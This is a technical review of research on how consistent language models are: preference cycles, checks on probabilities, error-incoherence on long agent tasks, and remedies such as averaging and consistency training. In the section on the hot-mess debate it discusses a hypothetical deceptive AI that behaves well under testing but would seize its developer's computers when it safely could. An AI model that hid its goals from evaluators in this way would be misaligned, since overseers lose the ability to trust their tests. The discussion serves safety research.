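| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, and it helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 by a wide margin. Larger models did not consistently do better. GPT-5.4 mini outscored the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the much smaller and older Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0 percent without reasoning, slightly above GPT-5.4's score with reasoning.

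When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it chose the better one 99 percent of the time, even without reasoning, so the models' failures did not come from an inability to rank the versions. GPT-5.4 didn't apply this ranking reliably when comparing the versions with something else.

A high score on this test can be misleading. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but on average its choices changed little between the worst and best versions. A model that would rather cure a disease than own any generator passes by choosing the cure every time. It may well be coherent, but its answers don't show how it responds to better generators.

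A low score can mislead too, because a tiny dip in a model's preferences counts as a failure. The lowest score, 10.1 percent, belonged to a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text, although its preferences followed quality more reliably than those of most other models. The researchers calculated this model's preferences from its exact word probabilities instead of counting choices, so even tiny dips could register.

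Ajayi and colleagues also report that coherence is lowest on personal freedom and religion, and suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. Their sample is too small to support this, since it contains only three sets on personal freedom and one on religion.

### Prices and trade-offs

Some experimental systems ask a language model how much a user would pay for various things and then choose on the user's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such answers were consistent with each other. They gave six models short descriptions of what a user wants, such as a cheap flight or a spacious apartment. They then asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

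If the value of an offer is the item's worth to the user minus its price, a model's estimates of what the user would pay for two items determine the discount that would make the offers equally attractive. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $150 for a basic hotel room and $400 for a better one, and the rooms cost $100 and $550. The basic room is worth $50 more than its price and the better room is worth $150 less, so the better room would have to become $200 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model gives $300 when asked for this discount directly, no single set of values can explain all its answers.

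Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and found the values that best fit the average answers. For all six models, they could reject the hypothesis that the answers were fully consistent. The typical remaining error was between 1.6 and 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and between 19 and 45 percent for hotels. The hotel questions were unusual because they included half-star rooms at $1,000 a night.

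The two kinds of question sometimes led to opposite choices, much as people choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the long shot. This happened clearly in 6 of 48 comparisons for Claude Opus 4.8 and in one for GPT-5.5. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they can't say which choice a user would have wanted or whether people would have been more consistent.

Breaking a comparison into smaller steps made the models less consistent. The trade-off between a five-hour flight and a seven-hour one should equal the sum of the trade-offs for the steps between them. When the researchers increased the number of steps from 2 to 16, the average gap between the two rose from 6 to 12 percent of the price for GPT-5.5 and from 8 to 36 percent for GPT-OSS-120B. Rounding may contribute, since a model that values a two-hour saving at $40 and each quarter of an hour at $10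 will reach $80 after eight steps. But the researchers tested only four such sequences of steps.

The more capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all had smaller errors than the other three models on apartments and hotels. On flights, however, GPT-OSS-120B had a smaller error than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

The number of statistically clear conflicts is a poor guide to which model is more consistent. On flights, the average error was 5.0 percent for Qwen 3.6 27B and 4.0 percent for GPT-5.5. But the two kinds of question gave clearly different values in only 5 of 18 comparisons for Qwen, and in all 18 for GPT-5.5. This is probably because Qwen's answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which made its conflicts harder to distinguish from noise.

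### Two routes to one probability

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested credences instead of preferences, using seven models that include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The test concerns the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z)

Here z stands for each possible state of something unknown, and P(X | z) is the probability of X if that state holds. In one of Potash's examples, a textile plant may close, and a newspaper that may be careful or careless reports that it will stay open. Given the records that the model receives, the newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The chance that the plant will close is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be

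0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call. The gap between the direct answer and the calculated one is measured in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.08 is about 2 percentage points and one of 0.37 is about 9 points.

To separate noise from persistent inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Averaging the three gaps removes only part of the noise. A perfectly coherent model as noisy as GLM 5.3 would still have a typical gap of about 0.31 after averaging (0.53 / √3), so the calculation subtracts this remaining noise:

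persistent gap² = average of (mean gap)² − noise² / 3

| Model | Average gap | Noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
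| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can be larger than the average gap, as it is for DeepSeek, because it gives extra weight to large conflicts and covers fewer questions. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's is mostly noise, which asking the questions repeatedly would reduce. Gemini's judgements conflict in much the same way however Potash words the question.

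The persistent gaps mostly differ in size and direction from question to question, so a designer can't remove them by applying the same correction to every answer. The Bayesian sampler implies that such a correction would work for people's average answers. The small overall tendencies also differ between models, with Haiku's direct answers tending to be higher than its calculated ones and Gemini's lower.

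All seven models passed simpler tests. Their probabilities for the possible states typically added up to within 0.02 of 1, and gaps were tiny when the question gave every number needed for a single calculation. Gaps were largest when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was described in words such as "usually". On these questions, the average gap ranged from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku.

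The further a model's direct answer was from its calculated answer, the less accurate the direct answer tended to be. The correlation between the size of this gap and the direct answer's error was between 0.40 and 0.62 within each model, so a designer could use large gaps as warning signs. Part of the correlation is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. For every model, the calculated answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in fewer than half the cases.

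Potash found no link between coherence and the length of a model's reasoning. The two most coherent models wrote the least, while DeepSeek, the third most coherent, wrote more than thirty times as much. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within the same model. The wording that prompted more reasoning did not make the gap larger or smaller. This is compatible with the benefit of reasoning in GPT-5.4, because Ajayi and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, whereas all of Potash's models reasoned.

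The study gives only limited evidence about whether more capable models judge more consistently. Opus was clearly more coherent than Haiku, a smaller model from the same developer, but the sample includes no other comparison of this kind. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Grok on low and GLM and DeepSeek on high. The estimates of persistent gaps rest on 83 cases from 57 sets of records, so most of the intervals are wide. Potash worked alone.

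### Fitting old choices and predicting new ones

Mazeika and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with the others if we distinguish two tests of coherence. One is whether some set of utilities fits an agent's choices among a fixed list of options. The other is whether those choices predict what the agent will do when the options change or when someone asks about them differently.

Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a horse and a horse to a $500 voucher. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices, and any other ranking of the three could also be fitted with utilities. Adding a fourth option can reveal an inconsistency that wasn't visible with three. If the model also prefers a $400 voucher to the kayak, and $500 to $400, its preferences are circular and no utilities fit them all.

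Fitting is still a real test when the list is long, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and an agent that answered carelessly would produce many cycles. The large models' low rate of cycles is therefore good evidence that they rank familiar descriptions stably. It is weaker evidence that their rankings depend on the features that make an outcome good or bad, which someone would need to know to predict their choices in a new situation.

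The other studies use more demanding tests. Any list of flight prices is consistent by itself, so Ford and colleagues find conflicts only when they compare it with the trade-offs. Potash likewise compares a probability with others that imply it. Mazeika and colleagues' own test with gambles falls between the two kinds, because it uses the utilities of outcomes to predict the value of new combinations.

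The scores also make the disagreement look larger than it is, because the tests differ in difficulty. Strict monotonicity requires six steps in a row without a fall. If each step has an independent 8 percent chance of a fall, only 61 percent of results pass (0.92⁶), which is close to the average in Ajayi and colleagues' study. Their steps are also small, whereas three outcomes picked at random from a list of 500 are usually far apart in value. Ford and colleagues note that people's circular choices occur mostly among options of nearly equal value.

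Even in the stricter test, the models' preferences generalised to some extent. Ajayi and colleagues held back a fifth of the comparisons and tried to predict them. Taking each version's quality into account improved the predictions for about 95 percent of the sets. So models usually respond in the right direction when a version improves, but not reliably enough to keep seven versions in order.

| Measure | More capable models | Reasoning |
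|---|---|---|
| Cycles among fixed outcomes | Better | Not tested separately |
| Valuing gambles by their outcomes | Better | Not tested separately |
| Discounting without reversals | Worse | Not tested separately |
| Cycles among questions to answer | Better, though partly because of position bias | Not separated from capability |
| Cycles among professional tasks | No clear trend without position-biased models | Not separated from capability |
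| Preference follows improvement | No clear trend | Better in five of six models |
| Prices match trade-offs | Mixed | Not tested separately |
| Law of total probability | Opus better than Haiku, otherwise unclear | No link with length |

Only the comparisons with and without reasoning hold the model fixed. Models of different sizes also differ in their training, and developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this process, called distillation, may make small models more coherent and so explain Mini's high score, but they haven't tested the idea. All five studies rely mainly on short questions and choices, so they provide little evidence about how much a model's results vary between attempts at one long task. None of them gave a model the chance to find and repair its own inconsistencies, so Omohundro's prediction about self-improving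 systems remains untested.

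## Whether AI failures grow more erratic on longer tasks

A language model working as an agent may take hundreds of actions on one task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. If it fails and someone restarts the task from the beginning, it may fail in the same way, which suggests a persistent fault, or it may fail differently or succeed. The difference matters to people who worry that an AI system could pursue a goal its developers did not intend, because a system with a settled wrong goal should fail in much the same way each time.

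### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) noted that many arguments about dangerous AI assume a superintelligent system would consistently pursue one fixed goal. He doubted this because people, the most intelligent animals, often work against their own aims. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

To test it, he recruited 14 researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities: animals and other organisms, famous people, organisations and machine-learning models. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal would explain each entity's behaviour. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities that one group considered more intelligent tended to be those that the other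 group considered less coherent.

The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that purposeful behaviour can look incoherent to people who don't understand it. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

He also acknowledged that a less coherent agent can be more effective. Suppose an agent's effectiveness is its capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it scores 50, while one with a capability of 1,000 that applies a fifth scores 200. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub considered the arguments too weak to support the conclusion and suggested asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

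### Splitting errors into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with measurements. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, generally gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is the spread of its results around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of tasks divided by the total error. A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means its errors have no common direction.

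The programming tasks give the simplest example. The researchers tested the model's code and scored each test 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose the code passes a test in 80 percent of attempts. The average error is then 0.2. The average score is 0.2 below 1, so the squared bias is 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, or 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8, which equals the pass rate. The same holds for any single test with pass rate p, because p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p. If every test in a set counts equally, error-incoherence for the set is the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test that the model has just failed.

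Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in credences or preferences. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0, even if that answer contradicts its answers to related questions.

| Task | What the model does | What varies between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | Chance, and ten different sets of example questions |
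| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes 500 faults in real software | Chance |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers safety questions, such as how it would react to being disconnected | Chance |
| Synthetic optimiser | Moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function | The starting point |

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. For some safety questions, which had no answer options, Hägele and colleagues converted the models' written answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured only how much these lists varied.

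### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions into equal-sized groups by the average length of a model's reasoning or by the number of actions it took. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. This was true for exam questions, programming and safety questions, except for a few sets of open-ended safety questions.

More mistakes do not necessarily raise error-incoherence, which answers one reader's objection that failures obviously grow more erratic on longer tasks because harder tasks take longer and lead to more mistakes. Suppose a short programming task has ten tests, and the model always passes the same nine and fails the other. Its error is 0.1 and its error-incoherence is 0. If it always failed the same two of ten tests on a longer task, its error would double but its error-incoherence would still be 0. Error-incoherence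 would rise only if the model passed some tests on one attempt and failed them on another.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but the errors in the longer attempts were much less consistent.

The results for model size were mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model spent on them, a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models were more accurate in every group and had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise, but Llama 3 did not. Length of reasoning predicted error-incoherence better than size did. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on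 questions that needed the same amount of reasoning.

In the synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that descends towards the lowest point of a long, narrow valley. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The researchers suggest that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

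That variance means something different from the variance in the other experiments. The synthetic models always chose the most likely next digit, so each would have repeated its path exactly from the same starting point. The variance here therefore measures how much the end of the path depends on where it began, not how much identical attempts differ.

### When a steadier model scores worse

A model can become more reliable while its error-incoherence rises.

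| | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| After improvement | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.9 |

The improved model makes a fifth as much error as the original, and its results vary less than a third as much. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its bias fell by an even larger proportion, so it is still the better choice for a job.

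*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes a further problem when a model answers with a single letter. The main measure averages the answers in a way that puts nearly all the weight on the most common letter. If that letter is right, the bias almost vanishes and the error-incoherence is close to 1, whether the model was wrong once in 30 attempts or ten times. In general, the error-incoherence for one question is approximately

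(1 − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

Suppose a small model gives the right letter in 40 percent of attempts and the same wrong letter in the other 60 percent. Its error-incoherence is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. If a larger model gives the right letter in 60 percent of attempts and that wrong letter in 40 percent, its error-incoherence is about 1, although it is right more often and its answers vary exactly as much. This could make larger models look more erratic on hard questions, where small models often give one wrong answer more than any other.

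In their main results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues avoided the problem by asking the models for the probability of each option. They also report similar trends with squared error, which changes less abruptly. Under that measure, the reversal raises the ratio only from 0.4 to 0.6.

Faulty answer keys could also affect the comparison between models of different sizes, because the calculations assume every key is right. A model that reliably gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key appears to have a consistent bias. As models improve on easy questions, such cases would make up more of the remaining error, which may explain part of the fall in error-incoherence on those questions.

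### Whether length is the cause

Another critic argued that differences between longer and shorter attempts may reflect the questions more than the models. A short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one might make a case for any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers whichever model was used. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule out this explanation.

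Another experiment in the same study suggests that length itself does little to make errors more erratic. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Incoherence should have risen if longer reasoning made errors more erratic, so it seems more likely that something else makes an attempt both long and erratic.

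One possible explanation is a bad start. In an experiment reported in *Re²* (2026), researchers cut off incorrect answers after 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of their length and had models continue from there. The more of the incorrect reasoning they kept, the further accuracy fell below that of a fresh attempt. If attempts go wrong at different places and rarely recover, they will tend to be long and reach different answers.

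Models can also follow very long chains of reasoning when each step is easy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of up to 128 inferences of the form "A is true, and if A then B, so B is true". Most models managed the longest chains. The 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-OSS got every valid trial right, while the weakest of the small reasoning models got 70 percent. The test measured accuracy, not variance, and an agent fixing software has to choose its next step as well as carry it out. But the results make it doubtful that the number of steps alone causes failure.

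### How errors build up over a course of action

Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates as an agent acts, unless something corrects it. Suppose a delivery robot drifts left or right by a random amount every metre, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The errors partly cancel, so after 100 metres the standard deviation is 10 cm rather than 100 cm. If the robot checks its position every metre and removes half of any deviation, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.2 cm.

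An agent cannot make such corrections when its actions are irreversible. If it emails the wrong customer, deletes the only copy of a file or spends its budget, it has to continue from there. If two attempts differ in one such action, the agent faces a different problem in each, so its later actions are likely to differ too. Irreversibility also makes it impractical to average many attempts, a method that works well on exam questions.

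Accumulation alone does not explain why variance makes up a larger share of the error on longer tasks. Suppose the robot never corrects its course, and a worn wheel also pulls it 0.1 cm to the left every metre.

| Distance | Squared bias (cm²) | Variance (cm²) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 m | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 m | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

Steady errors add up in the same direction, so the squared bias grows with the square of the task's length, while the variance from random errors grows only in proportion to length. For error-incoherence to rise with length, an agent's steady errors must be very small, or the agent must correct them better than it corrects random ones. Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

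The way researchers score a task also affects how erratic failures appear. Suppose an agent has an independent 1 percent chance of ruining its task at every step. It completes 61 percent of tasks with 50 steps but only 0.7 percent of tasks with 500 steps. If researchers score only success or failure, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so it falls from 0.61 to 0.007. Failures on the longer tasks then look almost perfectly systematic, even though they are all due to chance.

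### From erratic errors to goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of an unintended goal. In their example, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still worry that developers may reward the wrong goal in training, because a capable system would learn to pursue that goal consistently. They think their findings are a reason to give this risk relatively more attention.

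In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM disputes the inference. A powerful model with almost no bias and only slightly more variance would have very high error-incoherence, but this would not show that the model is safe. RobertM also objects that small models in the synthetic experiment miss the target because they lack ability rather than because they have a different goal. He thinks their results reveal almost nothing about a superintelligent system with bad goals.

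One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The team revised both the paper and its blog post. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the revised paper uses "error-incoherence". The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result about longer tasks as the most robust finding.

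The researchers replied that error-incoherence still tells us something about goals, because if a model has high error-incoherence, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across copies or over time. A system that secretly pursued a fixed goal of its own would make consistent errors, which would count as bias.

That is true only if the system's behaviour during testing reflects its goal. As RobertM remarked in the same discussion, a deceptive system would look friendly while it was being measured. Suppose a system makes small random mistakes on exam questions but would take control of its developer's computers at the first safe opportunity. If no test offers that opportunity, its error-incoherence will be close to 1. The study is therefore useful evidence about mistakes on tasks with known answers, but it provides very little about hidden goals.

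Hägele and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect erratic failures. They argue that very few of the ways a complex system could behave consistently optimise one goal, so few that a random choice would have no chance of finding one. RobertM answers that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers do not choose systems at random. One of the researchers agreed that every useful property takes work to produce, and said that this was the point. If so, the argument gives no reason to expect training to produce either the right goal or skill in pursuing a goal before the other.

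A third critic thinks the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to look up information that would reveal a danger, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The critic proposed repeating the failed attempts with the forgotten instruction inserted just before the decision, and then with a prompt to seek more information. Any failures that remained would point to a problem with the agent's values. The critic expected forgetting to explain most of the rise on longer tasks, but did not run the experiment.

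### Evidence from later agents

Hägele and colleagues ran their tests in the summer of 2025, and no one appears to have fully replicated them on the newest models yet. Several later studies cover parts of the question. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) gave ten models 396 tasks of different lengths, with three attempts at each task in each of two set-ups. Every model succeeded less often on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the effect depended heavily on the kind of work. A score for how gracefully performance declines fell by 0.46 for software engineering and by only 0.03 for extracting structured information.

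The study also compares how much success varies on long and short tasks, but this comparison can mislead because variance depends on the success rate. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest when p is 50 percent. If a model's success rate falls from 90 to 50 percent on longer tasks, its variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25 without any other change in how it fails.

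Newer agents still give different results on repeated attempts. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested agents on tasks drawn from scientific software. In 28 percent of the combinations of model and task, the first three attempts included both a success and a failure. Results were mixed in this way on 33 of 85 tasks for Gemini, 29 for Kimi, and only 8 for OpenAI's Astra. Astra's low count doesn't show that its failures are more systematic, because a model that nearly always succeeds will also have few mixed results.

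An agent that succeeds every time may still behave unpredictably along the way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore measures whether an agent's results agree across runs, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of money and computing. An agent that reaches the right result by a different route each time is harder to audit.

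*Memphis* (2026), in which agents directed simulated workers on a practical project, provides the clearest evidence of systematic failure on a long task. The researchers ran several versions of the simulation, each with a different random seed, which fixes the chance events. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated its failures in all three rounds of testing. It had some wiring done too late in one version, gave up looking for lights in another and improvised unsuitable stands in a third. In an earlier simulator with different code and different workers, 14 of 16 audited attempts failed because of improvised stands.

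These results come from a few attempts at one project, but they show how much the split between bias and variance depends on what researchers hold fixed. Researchers who repeated a single version would conclude that Sol fails systematically, but if they pooled all the versions, they would see late wiring, missing lights and bad stands, and might conclude that it fails erratically.

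## What design can do to reduce or offset inconsistency

When an agent's answers conflict only because they vary at random, a designer can reduce the conflict by asking several times and averaging. If the noise has a typical size of s, the persistent gap is m, and the agent gives k answers with independent errors, the typical gap that remains is

√(m² + s²/k)

Potash found that GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were about equally noisy (0.53 and 0.50 in log-odds), but the persistent gap was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging reduces noise but not a persistent gap, so it should help GLM much more.

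| Answers averaged | Gap for GLM 5.3 | Gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

These figures are calculations from rough estimates of m, not test results. They also assume that the designer rewords the question each time, because Potash measured noise across wordings. If all 25 answers came from one wording, any effect of that wording would remain in the average.

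Andrews and Sarkar tried averaging GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts. The guaranteed profit from the averaged forecasts can never exceed the average guaranteed profit from the separate sets. But averaging helped only a little here, because the model nearly always repeated its answers exactly.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in the science test GPQA and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a question has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, averaging 16 answers reduces the variance to 0.01. The total error falls from 0.20 to 0.05, of which 0.04 is squared bias.

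A majority vote can be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a vote among 25 attempts is wrong about 85 percent of the time.

An agent cannot average attempts at an irreversible action, but a programming agent can work on several copies of a program and keep the version that passes the most tests. Some actions also make no sense when averaged. If half of a car's plans go left around a tree and half go right, the average plan hits the tree. A designer can still have the agent average its estimates before it acts, such as estimates of how likely it is to have the right email address.

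### Asking related questions together

GPT-OSS-120B became almost fully coherent when it received all 14 questions about a stock in one query. Smaller groups helped only if the questions were closely related. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely related events increased it.

The model became more coherent when Andrews and Sarkar told it in the query how often past returns had fallen in each range. It became much less coherent when they told it to count those returns itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgement. Designers therefore have to test such instructions, even when they seem sensible.

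Putting every related question into one query works only for small problems. Dividing one day's return into four ranges gives 14 events worth asking about, but doing the same for each of four days gives 256 possible outcomes and about 10⁷⁷ events. The designer also has to know which questions will come up, and different users may ask them months apart.

### Checks that need no right answer

A designer can check a system's answers for conflicts even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this for systems whose answers people cannot grade, either because the systems are better than people or because the answers depend on future events. They found that a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, that GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better again,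 and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after they added a crime to his record.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed ten checks for forecasts and a common scale for violations. They imagine a market in which a trader can change a forecast from p to q. The trader's profit is ln(q) − ln(p) dollars if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't. The size of a violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

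Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. The trader does best by changing these to 0.449 and 0.551, which earns about one cent whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a violation this large or larger as a failure. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.1, but the trader could earn nearly six cents from them. The scale gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1 because giving a 1 percent chance to something that should have 11 percent is a large mistake.

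On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites 58 percent of the time. It failed almost as often when the second question was a paraphrase of the first.

Some checks predicted accuracy well. One tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of A and B. On the website questions, the size of a model's violations of this rule correlated at 0.92 with the squared error of its forecasts. For the check on opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news articles, so passing a single simple check is weak evidence of accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested few models, and they acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

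### Repairing the forecasts

The trader's new prices are coherent, so a designer could use them in place of the original forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that does this with GPT-4o mini. When it receives a question, it generates a related one, gets the model's forecasts for both, and returns the trader's new price for the first question as its forecast.

The repair made the model more consistent on the targeted rules, especially the rule for opposites. Repeating the repair increased consistency further, but each repetition on a pair of questions doubles the number of calls to the model. The repair did not reliably improve the model's accuracy or its consistency on other rules.

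This is compatible with the accuracy argument, because the right move to coherent credences is guaranteed only to reduce the total error across all the questions involved, whatever happens. Changing 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.449 and 0.551 improves the total logarithmic score, but if the event happens, the forecast for the event gets worse. The guaranteed improvement is also less than 1 percent of the total penalty.

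Local repairs can also leave answers inconsistent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. If the forecaster repairs each answer using only the answer to the next wording, the first two become about 0.55 and 0.65, which still differ.

When two answers conflict, which one is more likely to be right depends on the model. In the large conflicts Potash examined, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time for Gemini but only 28 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5. A designer who has tested the model on questions with known answers can use the results to decide which answer to trust. Without such a test, it may be more useful to treat the conflict as a reason to get more evidence than to average the two answers.

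### Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

Training can reduce persistent inconsistencies that averaging leaves in place. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua et al., 2024) describes a method that pairs a plain question with a version containing a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. It trains the model to respond to the cued version as it responds to the plain one. The method needs no correct answers, because the model's own response to the plain question is the target.

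Training on one kind of cue also reduced biased reasoning for eight other kinds, so the model learned more than how to ignore one phrase. But the method requires a version of the question without the cue. It cannot directly correct a preference for the first option in a list, because every list has a first option.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan and colleagues (2025) compared training a model to give similar outputs for two versions of a prompt with training its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to be similar for both. They tested whether each method reduced sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear, and whether it made the model more resistant to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Training on outputs protected better against jailbreaks, but training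 on activations hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests.

### Penalties for incoherence

A developer could also measure incoherence during training and penalise it. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes three such penalties but has not trained a model with any of them. The first applies to credences and equals the guaranteed betting profit that he and Sarkar measured.

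The second is for preferences. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit on each of two days.

| Day | Apple price | Orange price | The model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | $8 |

Each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left. No fixed preferences explain both choices if the model always prefers more fruit to less. The conflict disappears if the test counts a basket as affordable only when it costs less than 80 percent of the budget, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

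The third penalty applies to credences and preferences together, because a model can have coherent credences and still fail to act on them. Suppose it buys more tickets on rain than on no rain even though the rain tickets cost more. Later, with no new information about the weather, it buys more tickets on no rain when those cost more. If the model is risk-averse or risk-neutral, no single credence in rain explains both purchases. Andrews found no published tests of this kind on language models.

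Each penalty is zero when some set of credences, preferences or both explains all the answers. The fruit penalty can miss some exact ties, but random prices avoid them. A model that scores zero has passed every test of that kind of rationality that can be run on its answers. But Andrews stresses that the credences and preferences could still be terrible, so he would use the penalties only alongside other training signals.

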